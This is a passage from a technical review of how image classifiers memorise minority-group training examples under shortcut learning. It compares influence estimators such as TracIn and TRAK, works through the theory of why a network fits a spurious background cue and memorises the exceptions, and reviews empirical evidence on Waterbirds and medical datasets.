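$$\text{TracIn}_i=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_c;z_i)\rVert^2$$

The computation requires one gradient per example at each checkpoint. The first-order approximation is good, with a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step on MNIST.

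But TracIn does not compare the network with one trained without the example. Every example with a non-zero gradient gets a positive score, including those that the network would have classified correctly anyway. TracIn also treats clusters of similar examples very differently from the memorisation score. If gradient descent with small steps fits ten identical examples, lowering the loss on each from 1 to 0, each example accounts for a tenth of the fall in its own loss and has a self-influence of 0.1. In the ridge example, removing one of ten identical examples changed the prediction by only 0.001. Garima and colleagues consider TracIn's treatment of clusters an advantage, since the copies matter collectively. Because of this difference, a cluster of similar minority images could have high TracIn scores and low memorisation scores.

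Computing TracIn on the last layer alone makes it even less specific to memorisation. The score at each checkpoint is then the squared error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the squared length of the image's feature vector. An image that the network learns late usually scores highly, whether the network eventually learns the image's core feature or memorises the image.

The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final network gives noisy results, because the gradients are tiny by then. In their MNIST experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last checkpoint did. Yet *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save compute, and that outliers with very large gradients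 get inflated scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

The most worrying result for subgroups comes from CIFAR-10, where Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some images. Among the 10% of images with the highest self-influence, mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at the checkpoint from the 30th pass through the data, and mislabelled trucks at the one from the 150th. The researchers suggest that the network learns different classes at different times. If it also learns subgroups at different times, waterbirds on land could look the most memorised at one checkpoint and landbirds on water at another.

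### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate a trained network by a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train several networks, each on a random subset of the data.
2. For each network and each example, find the probability $p$ of the correct label and compute the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to $d$ numbers while roughly preserving the angles and lengths.
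4. Use a standard formula for logistic regression to estimate the effect of each example on every other, and average the results over the networks.
5. Subtract a constant from the size of each score, setting to zero any that are smaller than the constant.

The output is a table with a row and a column for every training example. The self-influence scores are on its diagonal. For a single network, before the last step, they are

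$$\tau_{ii}=\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of example $i$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix of all of them. The part before the bracket $(1-p_i)$ is the example's leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual its gradient is. The average leverage is $d/n$ (as long as the inverse exists), whatever the network has learned. TRAK scores for different values of $d$ are therefore not comparable.

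The factor $1-p_i$ makes the scores depend on the choice of networks. Suppose networks give an image's label a probability of 0.99 if they trained on the image and 0.2 if they didn't. If each network trains on a random half of the data, $1-p_i$ averages 0.405. If every network trains on all the data, it is 0.01, which makes the score about forty times smaller for the same leverage. Park and colleagues also allow several checkpoints from one training run, to save compute. If that run included the whole dataset, every network in the calculation comes from a run that included the image.

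Bayat and colleagues used the diagonal of TRAK to compare groups in Waterbirds. They define self-influence by leaving an example out of training, but they computed it from checkpoints saved during training. They don't report how many checkpoints or separately trained networks they used. Their scores are therefore better for comparing groups within one experiment than for measuring how much the network memorised.

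TRAK also omits part of the original formula, a division by a term that approaches zero when an example has high leverage. Park and colleagues found that this term had little effect on their results, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) follows them in leaving it out. But those results measured effects on other examples. For self-influence, the division can be essential. In the ridge example, it corrects the estimate for a single example from 0.083 to 0.909.

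The main test by Park and colleagues also didn't cover self-influence (the diagonal). They trained networks on 100 random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the networks' outputs on new examples. TRAK did as well as a method based on full retraining, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average, and clearly better than influence functions or TracIn. This is strong evidence for TRAK's estimates of cross-influence.

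### Cheaper proxies

Several simpler measures can stand in for self-influence, but each mixes memorisation with something else. High loss may mean that the network has not learned the example, and an example that it has fully memorised has low loss. Gradient length has the same problem, because misclassified examples have large gradients. Forgetting events are the times during training when a network goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. Their number can also be high for examples near a class boundary, and it depends on the learning rate. Feldman and Zhang say that forgetting is not directly related to their notion of memorisation. Input curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the image changes slightly. It can be high for an ambiguous image even if the network would make the same prediction without having trained on it. The error of held-out predictions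 comes closest to the memorisation score, but it is also high for examples that the network never learned.

### Influence functions compared with retraining

Researchers have disputed whether influence functions work in deep networks ever since Basu, Pope and Feizi compared them with retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). For each network, they chose a test image and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They removed these training images one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The networks get deeper from top to bottom.

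| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Width and weight decay also affected the correlation. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and removing weight decay from another network lowered it from 0.97 to 0.51. The last row of the table is discouraging because ResNet-50 is the network most often used for Waterbirds. However, these experiments measured effects on test images, and the correlations for self-influence could be higher or lower.

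Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But when they trained the original network for two more passes through the data, the loss on one of these images changed by 0.679, which could easily outweigh the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) consider the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examine the procedures used to validate influence functions.

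Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity. They divide the gap between an influence function and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining normally begins from random parameters, but an influence function describes changes near the parameters of the finished network.
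- **Damping.** Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature is equivalent to penalising movement away from the existing parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the network had not converged, part of the change after retraining comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.
- **Linearisation.** The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
- **Inversion.** Algorithms such as LiSSA give only an approximate answer.

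In their experiments, the first three accounted for most of the gap, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how a trained network changes when it no longer has to fit an example but must stay close to its existing parameters and keep its other predictions nearly unchanged. Later papers, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026), have adopted this interpretation.

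This explains only some of the results Basu and colleagues reported. They continued training from the existing parameters, so the difference in starting point cannot explain their low correlations. Retraining from scratch also gave similar results in the cases they checked, whereas Bae and colleagues count the starting point among the main causes of the gap.

The difference between the two quantities matters for memorisation because a network trained from the start without a particular image of a waterbird on land might learn different features and classify other waterbirds differently. The proximal Bregman response function largely rules out such changes by keeping the other predictions nearly fixed. A high value therefore shows that the finished network could stop fitting the image with little effect on the rest of the data. This is a reasonable sign of an example-specific fit, but it is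 not the difference in probabilities that the memorisation score measures.

### Random seeds and mislabelled digits

All the gradient methods can give different scores from one training run to the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The first of these images had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that if TracIn follows every training step, even two identical examples will almost certainly get different scores, because the network is trained on them at different times. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, but that score still depends on the training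 run.

Panda and colleagues propose f-INE, a measure that accounts for randomness in training. It is defined by how easily a statistical test could distinguish the results of many training runs with an example from those of many runs without it. The practical version uses one main training run and an auxiliary network that helps to cancel trends shared by the two. After each pass through the data, it compares gradients from a random batch that includes the example with gradients from a batch that doesn't. This takes about as much compute as TracIn. But the networks train on the example throughout, so the practical version doesn't reproduce the comparison in the definition.

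f-INE was tested by giving 20% of the MNIST training images a wrong label and ranking all the images by self-influence. A good method should put the mislabelled images near the top. f-INE found only 0.05% more of them than TracIn on average, but 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. TRAK did worst on this test, although it had been the best of the established gradient methods at predicting effects on other examples. In an earlier test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, Garima and colleagues found over 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the TracIn ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions.

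These tests show how well each method finds wrong labels, which is not quite the same as measuring memorisation. A network is slow to fit a randomly mislabelled digit, so any score that follows the loss during training should do well. The tests also don't cover correctly labelled minority examples or show whether a score of 0.6 means twice as much memorisation as 0.3. A more relevant test would train several hundred networks on random subsets of Waterbirds and compare the resulting scores with those from each gradient method, separately for each group.

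### What a subgroup analysis should report

Saying that minority examples have higher self-influence means little without naming the estimator, because a cluster of similar images can score high on TracIn and low on subset retraining. The meaning also depends on whether the score is based on accuracy, probability or loss, which layers are included, and any damping or projection size. For gradient methods, researchers should list the checkpoints and show whether the order of the groups changes between them. They should also report how many networks contributed to the score and how many of those had not trained on the example.

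Each group's average should be reported with its uncertainty, since the smallest group's average is normally the least certain. With subset retraining, each network has one accuracy on the group members it trained on and another on those it didn't. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference for each network, and the spread of these differences gives the standard error of the group's average. For the 56 waterbirds on land, each network trained on a 70% subset would leave out about 17 images. If networks got every training image right and 60% of the held-out ones, the difference would vary by roughly 0.1 between networks, depending on which images were left out. The standard error would be about 0.03 with ten networks and 0.01 with 100. Ten networks can therefore give a useful average for a group, even though they are far too few for individual images.

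This standard error applies only to those 56 images. For a claim about waterbirds on land in general, the small sample of images could add a standard error of about 0.07, which training more networks would not reduce. Gradient methods need repeated training runs with different seeds to estimate a comparable error, because scores from a single network do not show how much they would vary between runs.

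## How a shortcut leads a model to memorise the minority

A large enough network can fit every Waterbirds training image in more than one way. It could learn to recognise the birds and memorise only the images where the bird is hard to make out. Or it could use the background and memorise every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Both solutions fit the training set, so which one the network learns depends on the training procedure.

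### Counting the exceptions

In their 2020 study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues suggested that training favours memorising as few examples as possible. They tested this on artificial data, where they could control both features. Each example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The attribute equals the label in the majority groups and is its opposite in the minority groups. The input consists of 100 core values and 100 spurious values:

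$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{core}}I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}I)$$

Each core value is the label plus random noise, and each spurious value is the attribute plus random noise. The standard version has 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The noise variance is 100 for the core values but only 1 for the spurious values.

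Averaging the 100 core values reduces the noise variance to 1, so a rule based on that average gets about 16% of the examples wrong. Averaging the spurious values identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so a rule based on this shortcut gets only the minority examples wrong. The table gives the expected number of exceptions to each rule among 3,000 examples.

| Majority share | Noise variance of spurious values | Exceptions to the core rule | Exceptions to the shortcut rule |
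|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 476 | 300 |
| 50% | 1 | 476 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 476 | 681 |

The shortcut leaves less to memorise only in the first row, where the majority is large and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. These counts are rough, because a model can combine the two features.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic regression on random combinations of the inputs, with extra weight on the minority groups, and enlarged the model by adding combinations. In the standard version, the highest worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. The largest models fitted all of it but reached only about 45%. When the groups were equal in size, large models had better worst-group accuracy than any small model. Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious values were at least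 as informative as the core values. When they replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, a large model did best.

### The theorem

To prove a version of this result, Sagawa and colleagues reduced the input to one core value, one spurious value and $N$ noise features. Each example's noise features form a vector with a squared length of about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the model can put weight along one example's noise vector to change its prediction for that example without affecting the others. Here, an example counts as memorised if the weight along its noise vector is large. This definition uses the weights of a single model and doesn't involve leaving the example out.

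The proof relies on a known property of logistic regression. An example's margin is its label multiplied by the model's score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent without weight decay gradually approaches the direction of one particular solution. This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

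$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Memorising an example adds to the squared length of the weights, so a preference for small weights favours memorising fewer examples. Sagawa and colleagues compare solutions that use only one of the two features. With the shortcut, the squared length is at most a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples. With a noisy core feature, it is at least a multiple of $n/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$, where $n$ is the total number of examples, because the model has to memorise a fixed fraction of every group.

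The theorem extends this comparison to all solutions. It states that worst-group accuracy is at most one third, with high probability, if there are enough noise features and four other conditions hold:

- The minority is at most 1 in 2,001 of the training data and has at least 100 examples.
- The core feature has a noise variance of at least 1.
- The shortcut has a noise variance of at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.
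- $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, so that memorising is not too cheap.

For comparison, a model with no noise features can have a worst-group accuracy above 75%, but this requires extra weight on the minority, unlimited data and a noiseless shortcut.

The theorem requires at least 200,000 majority examples and a minority share of about 0.05%, which is far from benchmark conditions such as the 5% minority share in Waterbirds. It shows that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it occurs at more ordinary proportions comes from the simulations.

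### Model size and subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues also varied model size on real images, again giving extra weight to the minority groups. For CelebA, they changed the width of a small ResNet. For Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network.

| Dataset | Best small model, worst group in training | Best small model, worst group in testing | Models that fit all the training data, worst group in testing |
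|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.6% | 74.4% | Below 40% for the widest |
| Waterbirds | 82.3% | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. The small models got some minority training examples wrong but did much better than the larger models on new minority examples, as one would expect if they lacked the capacity to memorise and had to rely more on the core feature.

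This benefit of small models depended on the extra weight. Under ERM, worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds, whatever the model's size. A possible reason comes from the artificial data, where the predictor with the highest average accuracy adds up the evidence from both features. The attribute shifts its score by $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$, while the core values shift it by 2 on average, and in a minority example the two shifts usually have opposite signs. This predictor gets only about 46% of minority examples right, even though it has memorised nothing. In the simulations, ERM's worst-group accuracy stayed below 52% at every size. So when the core feature is noisy, preventing memorisation isn't enough to make ERM accurate on the minority.

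Giving the minority extra weight doesn't help a model that can fit every training example, because the minimum-norm solution doesn't depend on the weights. Discarding majority examples does change the solution, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer exceptions to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on this fraction of CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% and an average accuracy of 88.9%. The best small network, trained on all the data with extra weight on the minority, had 74.4% and 88.7%. On the reduced datasets, larger models did better on both measures.

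### A core feature without noise

The argument so far assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, which Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label. A model that recognised every bird would have no exceptions to memorise, so relying on the core feature would require less memorisation than relying on the shortcut.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a linear model can still rely on the shortcut. In their data, the core feature equals the label exactly. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but is ten times as large, and the remaining features are noise. Logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On new examples, it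 was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

This model had fewer weights than training examples, so it was not overparameterised in the usual sense. But its 298 noise features were enough to memorise the minority examples, of which there were only about 100. A model may have the capacity to memorise the exceptions, which is what matters here, even when it is far too small to memorise the whole dataset.

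Bayat and colleagues adapted this set-up to isolate the effect of memorisation. Each input has three parts:

$$x=(x_y,\ \gamma x_a,\ \epsilon)$$

The core feature $x_y$ depends on the label, the spurious feature $x_a$ depends on the attribute, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise that differs between examples. The scale $\gamma$ is 5, so the model learns the shortcut faster. The attribute matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples, so it does not help predict the label there.

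They trained the model by ERM with and without the example-specific noise. In both cases it began by using the shortcut and classified the majority correctly. Without the noise, the model could fit the minority only by shifting towards the core feature, and it eventually classified new examples from every group perfectly. With the noise, it used the noise to fit the minority examples and then failed on new ones. In a further simulation by Bayat and colleagues with two shortcuts, the model did no better than chance on the smallest groups.

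Their theorem covers the same two cases for a linear model. It assumes that the attribute matches the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. The number of examples $n$ goes to infinity, and the weight decay $\lambda$ goes to zero slowly enough that $\lambda\sqrt n$ still goes to infinity. The model then fits all the training data. If the example-specific noise vanishes, its predictions for new examples follow the label. They follow the attribute instead if the noise keeps a standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$ above zero and two more conditions hold:

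$$d\gg\log n\qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma\gg\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/n_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of noise features. According to Bayat and colleagues, the first condition keeps the noise vectors nearly at right angles to each other, and the second ensures the model learns the shortcut first.

These conditions look too weak. The last step of the proof uses a theorem by Puli and colleagues, which requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the data and $d$ to be at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, where $k$ is the number of minority examples. Bayat and colleagues leave out the factor $k$, but it is needed because a linear model can't fit thousands of minority examples through a few dozen noise features. Their theorem is safest to rely on when the minority is small and there are far more noise features than minority examples.

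### What each solution costs

Suppose the core feature now equals the label exactly. It then leaves no exceptions, so the shortcut's advantage must come from the size of the weights. The shortcut has a scale of 5, and each example's noise vector has a squared length of 1,000. The noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, as they would be with 100,000 noise features of variance 0.01. The model minimises the squared length of its weights while giving every training example a margin of at least 1.

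To use only the core feature, the model needs a weight of 1 on it, which costs 1.

To use the shortcut, the model needs a weight of only 1/5, because the shortcut is five times as large. This costs 1/25 and gives every majority example a margin of 1. But it gives every minority example a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2. A weight of 2/1,000 along the example's noise vector does this, at a cost of $(2/1000)^2\times 1000=4/1000$. For $m$ minority examples, the total is

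$$\frac{1}{25}+\frac{4m}{1000}$$

This is 0.08 for 10 minority examples and 2.04 for 500. The two solutions cost the same at 240.

A mixture of the core feature and the shortcut has a lower cost than either of the two solutions compared above. If the majority is too large to memorise and $c$ is the cost of the shortcut solution, the lowest-cost mixture gets a share $1/(1+c)$ of each majority margin from the shortcut and the rest from the core feature. For a new minority example, whose noise was not in the training data, the margin is the core feature's share minus the shortcut's.

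| Minority examples | Core feature only | Shortcut plus memorisation | Shortcut's share in the best mixture | Margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 93% | −0.85 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.44 | 69% | −0.39 |
| 240 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.04 | 33% | 0.34 |

The best mixture therefore starts to classify new minority examples correctly at the same point, 240, where the two simple solutions cost the same.

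The crossover depends much more on how large the weights must be to memorise an example than on the scale of the shortcut. Raising that scale from 5 to 100 moves the crossover only from 240 to 250. Reducing the squared length of the noise vectors from 1,000 to 100 moves it to 24, because shorter noise vectors need larger weights. Bayat and colleagues found a similar dependence in a regression task with noisy targets, where they trained each model until its loss was below $10^{-6}$. When the example-specific features were small, the model learned the true function and used these features only to fit the errors in the targets, which did no harm. When the features were ten times larger, the model learned the true function only partly.

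Subsampling, which discards majority examples, can help even when the core feature has no noise, although the number of majority examples doesn't appear in either cost. If the majority is small, the model can memorise it too. With ten examples in each group, memorising all 20 and using neither feature would have a cost of 0.02. And when the groups are the same size, the lowest-cost solution gives the shortcut no weight, because the shortcut would reduce one group's margins by as much as it increased the other's.

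The preference for the shortcut also depends on the loss function. Logistic regression allows margins to differ as long as the smallest is large enough, so minority examples can have smaller margins than the majority. Puli and colleagues prove that if every training example had the same margin, and there were fewer features than examples, a linear model would have to use the core feature alone. Least-squares regression comes close to this because it pulls each prediction towards an exact target. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that least-squares regression learns almost no dependence on the shortcut when there is plenty of data and no penalty on large weights. Adding a penalty creates the dependence, even though the model then no longer fits every example exactly. In the paper's random-features model, overparameterisation has the same effect as a larger penalty.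 A preference for small weights can therefore make a model rely on a shortcut without memorising any examples.

### The order of learning

The comparison concerns the end of training, while Bayat and colleagues are describing how the model gets there when they claim that memorisation leaves "no more incentives" to learn the core feature.

The gradient makes this concrete. In logistic regression, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to its error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. All examples push the core weight up. Majority examples push the shortcut weight up and minority examples push it down. With a 90% majority and a shortcut scale of 5, the average pushes are:

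| Stage | Majority error | Minority error | Push on core weight | Push on shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Model has learned the shortcut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Model has also memorised the minority | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

At the start of training, the shortcut weight grows four times as fast as the core weight, and each unit of shortcut weight affects the score five times as much. The shortcut weight stops growing when the model is 90% confident in the label that the attribute suggests, because the gradients from the majority and minority then cancel. Both groups' gradients still increase the core weight, and half of that increase comes from the minority. If the model has no other way to fit the minority, the core weight keeps growing until the core feature dominates.

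Memorisation removes most of the minority's contribution to the pushes on the core and shortcut weights. The push on the core weight falls from 0.18 to 0.10, and the shortcut weight starts to grow again because the minority no longer holds it back. All the pushes fade as the remaining errors shrink.

However, they never reach exactly zero, and a linear model that trains for long enough approaches the minimum-norm solution whatever order it learned things in. The model that Puli and colleagues trained still had an accuracy below 50% on their test data after 50,000 passes through the training set. Deep networks aren't guaranteed to approach a particular solution in this way, so what they learn first could have a lasting effect.

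There is direct evidence for the first stage in a deep network. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird. They also derive a condition for the shortcut to come first, using an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model:

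$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

Here $\alpha$ is the majority share, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. With a 95% majority, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature for the loss early in training to be below its starting value on majority examples and above it on minority examples. But the recorded outputs cover only a majority group, so they don't show whether the network went on to memorise the minority.

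How strongly a model memorises an example depends on how wrong it would otherwise be. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, prove this for regression models that have fixed features and fit their training data exactly. They use "spurious" for features unrelated to the label, such as random noise around a picture, which are example-specific features in the sense used here. If $f$ is the trained model and $f_{-1}$ is the same model trained without the first example, then

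$$f(z_1^s)\approx f_{-1}(z_1^s)+\gamma_\varphi\,\bigl(g_1-f_{-1}(z_1)\bigr)$$

where $z_1$ is the first example, $g_1$ is its label, and $z_1^s$ keeps its noise but replaces the picture. The constant $\gamma_\varphi$ depends on the type of model and is roughly the same for every example. The bracket is the error of the held-out prediction, which is also the example's self-influence.

Suppose both labels are 1, and the held-out prediction is 0.9 for a waterbird on water but −0.8 for a waterbird on land. The errors are 0.1 and 1.8, so the noise around the minority image has 18 times as much effect on the model's output. In this kind of model, a shortcut that gives wrong held-out predictions for minority examples makes the model memorise them heavily. This memorisation results from the poor predictions, so it isn't evidence of what caused them.

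### Networks that learn their own features

Linear models receive the core feature as a single number, but a neural network has to learn it from pixels or words, which may take much longer than learning the shortcut.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with features of adjustable difficulty. In one version, each feature is the product of several inputs that are either 1 or −1, and a feature with more inputs is harder to learn. They trained a two-layer network on a continual supply of new examples, so memorising them would not help. A shortcut delayed the learning of the core feature, especially if it was simple or strongly correlated with the label. But even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. This supports the claim by Bayat and colleagues that a shortcut does limited harm without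 memorisation. Networks trained on a limited dataset did worse when they were slow to learn the core feature, though the shortage of data could explain this as well as memorisation.

Qiu and colleagues also found cases in which the network learned both features at the same time, so a network does not always learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later.

A more recent result is less favourable to the memorisation account. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, also used a two-layer network and new examples at every step. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. The shortcut is a single input. They prove that the network's accuracy approaches 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut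 were absent. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify majority examples with large margins, their errors are small, so they contribute little to learning the core feature.

The proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. This matters because the push on the core weight, given in the second row of the table above, shrinks with the minority share $\lambda$. It is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.18 for a 10% minority but only 0.02 for a 1% minority. The same factor appears in the growth rate that LaBonte and Muthukumar derive for a simplified version of their network. A very small minority can therefore leave the core feature with almost no gradient, even if the network memorises nothing.

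The theorem also covers only a limited number of training steps. In simulations with a larger minority, several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Together with the results of Qiu and colleagues, this suggests that a shortcut alone delays learning of the core feature, and that the delay can outlast training if the minority is small enough. Memorisation could then make the delay permanent by removing what remains of the minority's gradient.

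Both studies found that the network used separate sets of neurons for the two features, and that it kept the shortcut even after learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that retraining only the last layer on balanced data therefore works so well because it mainly reduces the weights on the shortcut's neurons. In such a network, memorisation could only have removed the pressure to give the core feature more weight in the final layer, which is a weaker claim than Bayat and colleagues make.

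Pretraining can change how strong the core feature is relative to the shortcut before the network sees any minority examples. In the cost comparison, doubling the core feature's strength cuts the cost of using it from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the crossover from 240 minority examples to about 52. If the core feature is as strong as the shortcut, memorising exceptions never has the lower cost. This may partly explain why larger pretraining datasets raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds so much in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

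Model size can also have the opposite effect to the one Sagawa and colleagues found. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the difficulty of the core feature in an artificial dataset called Windmill. Larger models relied less on the shortcut at a given difficulty, and models of a given size relied on it more as the core feature became harder. A larger network can memorise more exceptions, but it can also represent a more complicated core feature. Enlarging the Waterbirds models of Sagawa and colleagues could do little to help them represent the core feature, because it only added random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network.

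## Evidence that trained networks memorise minority examples

Memorising a minority can be the easiest way for a linear model to fit it, but deep networks may behave differently. The most direct test would be to retrain networks on random subsets of a benchmark such as Waterbirds and compute memorisation scores, but most of the available evidence is less direct.

### Self-influence in minority groups

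Bayat and colleagues used the gradient method TRAK to estimate the self-influence of the Waterbirds training images. When the network was trained with ERM, the scores were higher in the minority groups than in the majority groups. They take this as a sign that the network memorised more of the minority.

Higher scores in these groups are expected, because a group's average memorisation score equals its test error when the network fits all its training images. In that case, the worst-group accuracy that Bayat and colleagues report for ERM would imply an average score of about 0.3 in the worst group. Their TRAK result could also show how memorisation varies within a group, but they present it only as plotted distributions for a single dataset.

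TRAK can also give a high score to an image that the network never fit, even though the image's true memorisation score is near 0, so the high scores may not reflect memorisation. Each group's training accuracy would show how many such images there were.

A study of medical data comes closer to the original definition. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random subset of about half the patients. For every record, they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with the confidence of those that hadn't. They expressed the difference as an AUC, the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident than one that wasn't. Because the subsets consist of whole patients, leaving out a record also leaves out the same patient's other records, which could otherwise have hidden its influence.

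They then looked at which patients' records were in the 1% with the highest AUC. In a dataset of emergency department visits, records from Black patients were 31% more common in this top 1% than in the whole dataset. Records from patients with cancer were 18% more common, and those from patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common. Knolle and colleagues found significant differences in most of their comparisons between patient groups, across several datasets.

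This is good evidence that training leaves clearer traces of some groups than of others, but even a very small trace can be easy to detect. Suppose that models trained on a record give its label an average probability of 0.97 and other models give it 0.96, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The AUC would be above 0.99, but the memorisation score would be only 0.01 based on probability and 0 based on accuracy. Knolle and colleagues measured the risk that an attacker could work out whose data a model was trained on, and a small but consistent difference is enough to create that risk.

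They also found that stronger traces can accompany better accuracy. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none for the smallest network to one in ten for a much larger pretrained one. The larger network was also considerably better at diagnosis, but only its average performance was measured, so accuracy for small groups may have changed differently.

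### Removing channels from a Waterbirds network

You et al. looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds by ERM. For each group, they found the channels (the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces) whose weights had the largest gradients on that group's training loss. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured the change in the group's training accuracy. The largest change was 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and 2.15 in the majority groups.

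In a second version, they removed the channels with the largest weights, which are the same for every group. The table gives the change in training accuracy in percentage points, ignoring its direction. The brackets show the approximate number of images this represents.

| Channels removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (35) | 0.38 (4) | 4.90 (9) | 3.57 (2) |
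| 2 | 0.57 (20) | 0.18 (2) | 3.07 (6) | 7.15 (4) |
| 3 | 0.94 (33) | 0.28 (3) | 1.63 (3) | 10.72 (6) |
| 5 | 3.70 (129) | 1.26 (13) | 20.72 (38) | 4.55 (3) |
| 10 | 4.06 (142) | 1.42 (15) | 20.01 (37) | 9.07 (5) |

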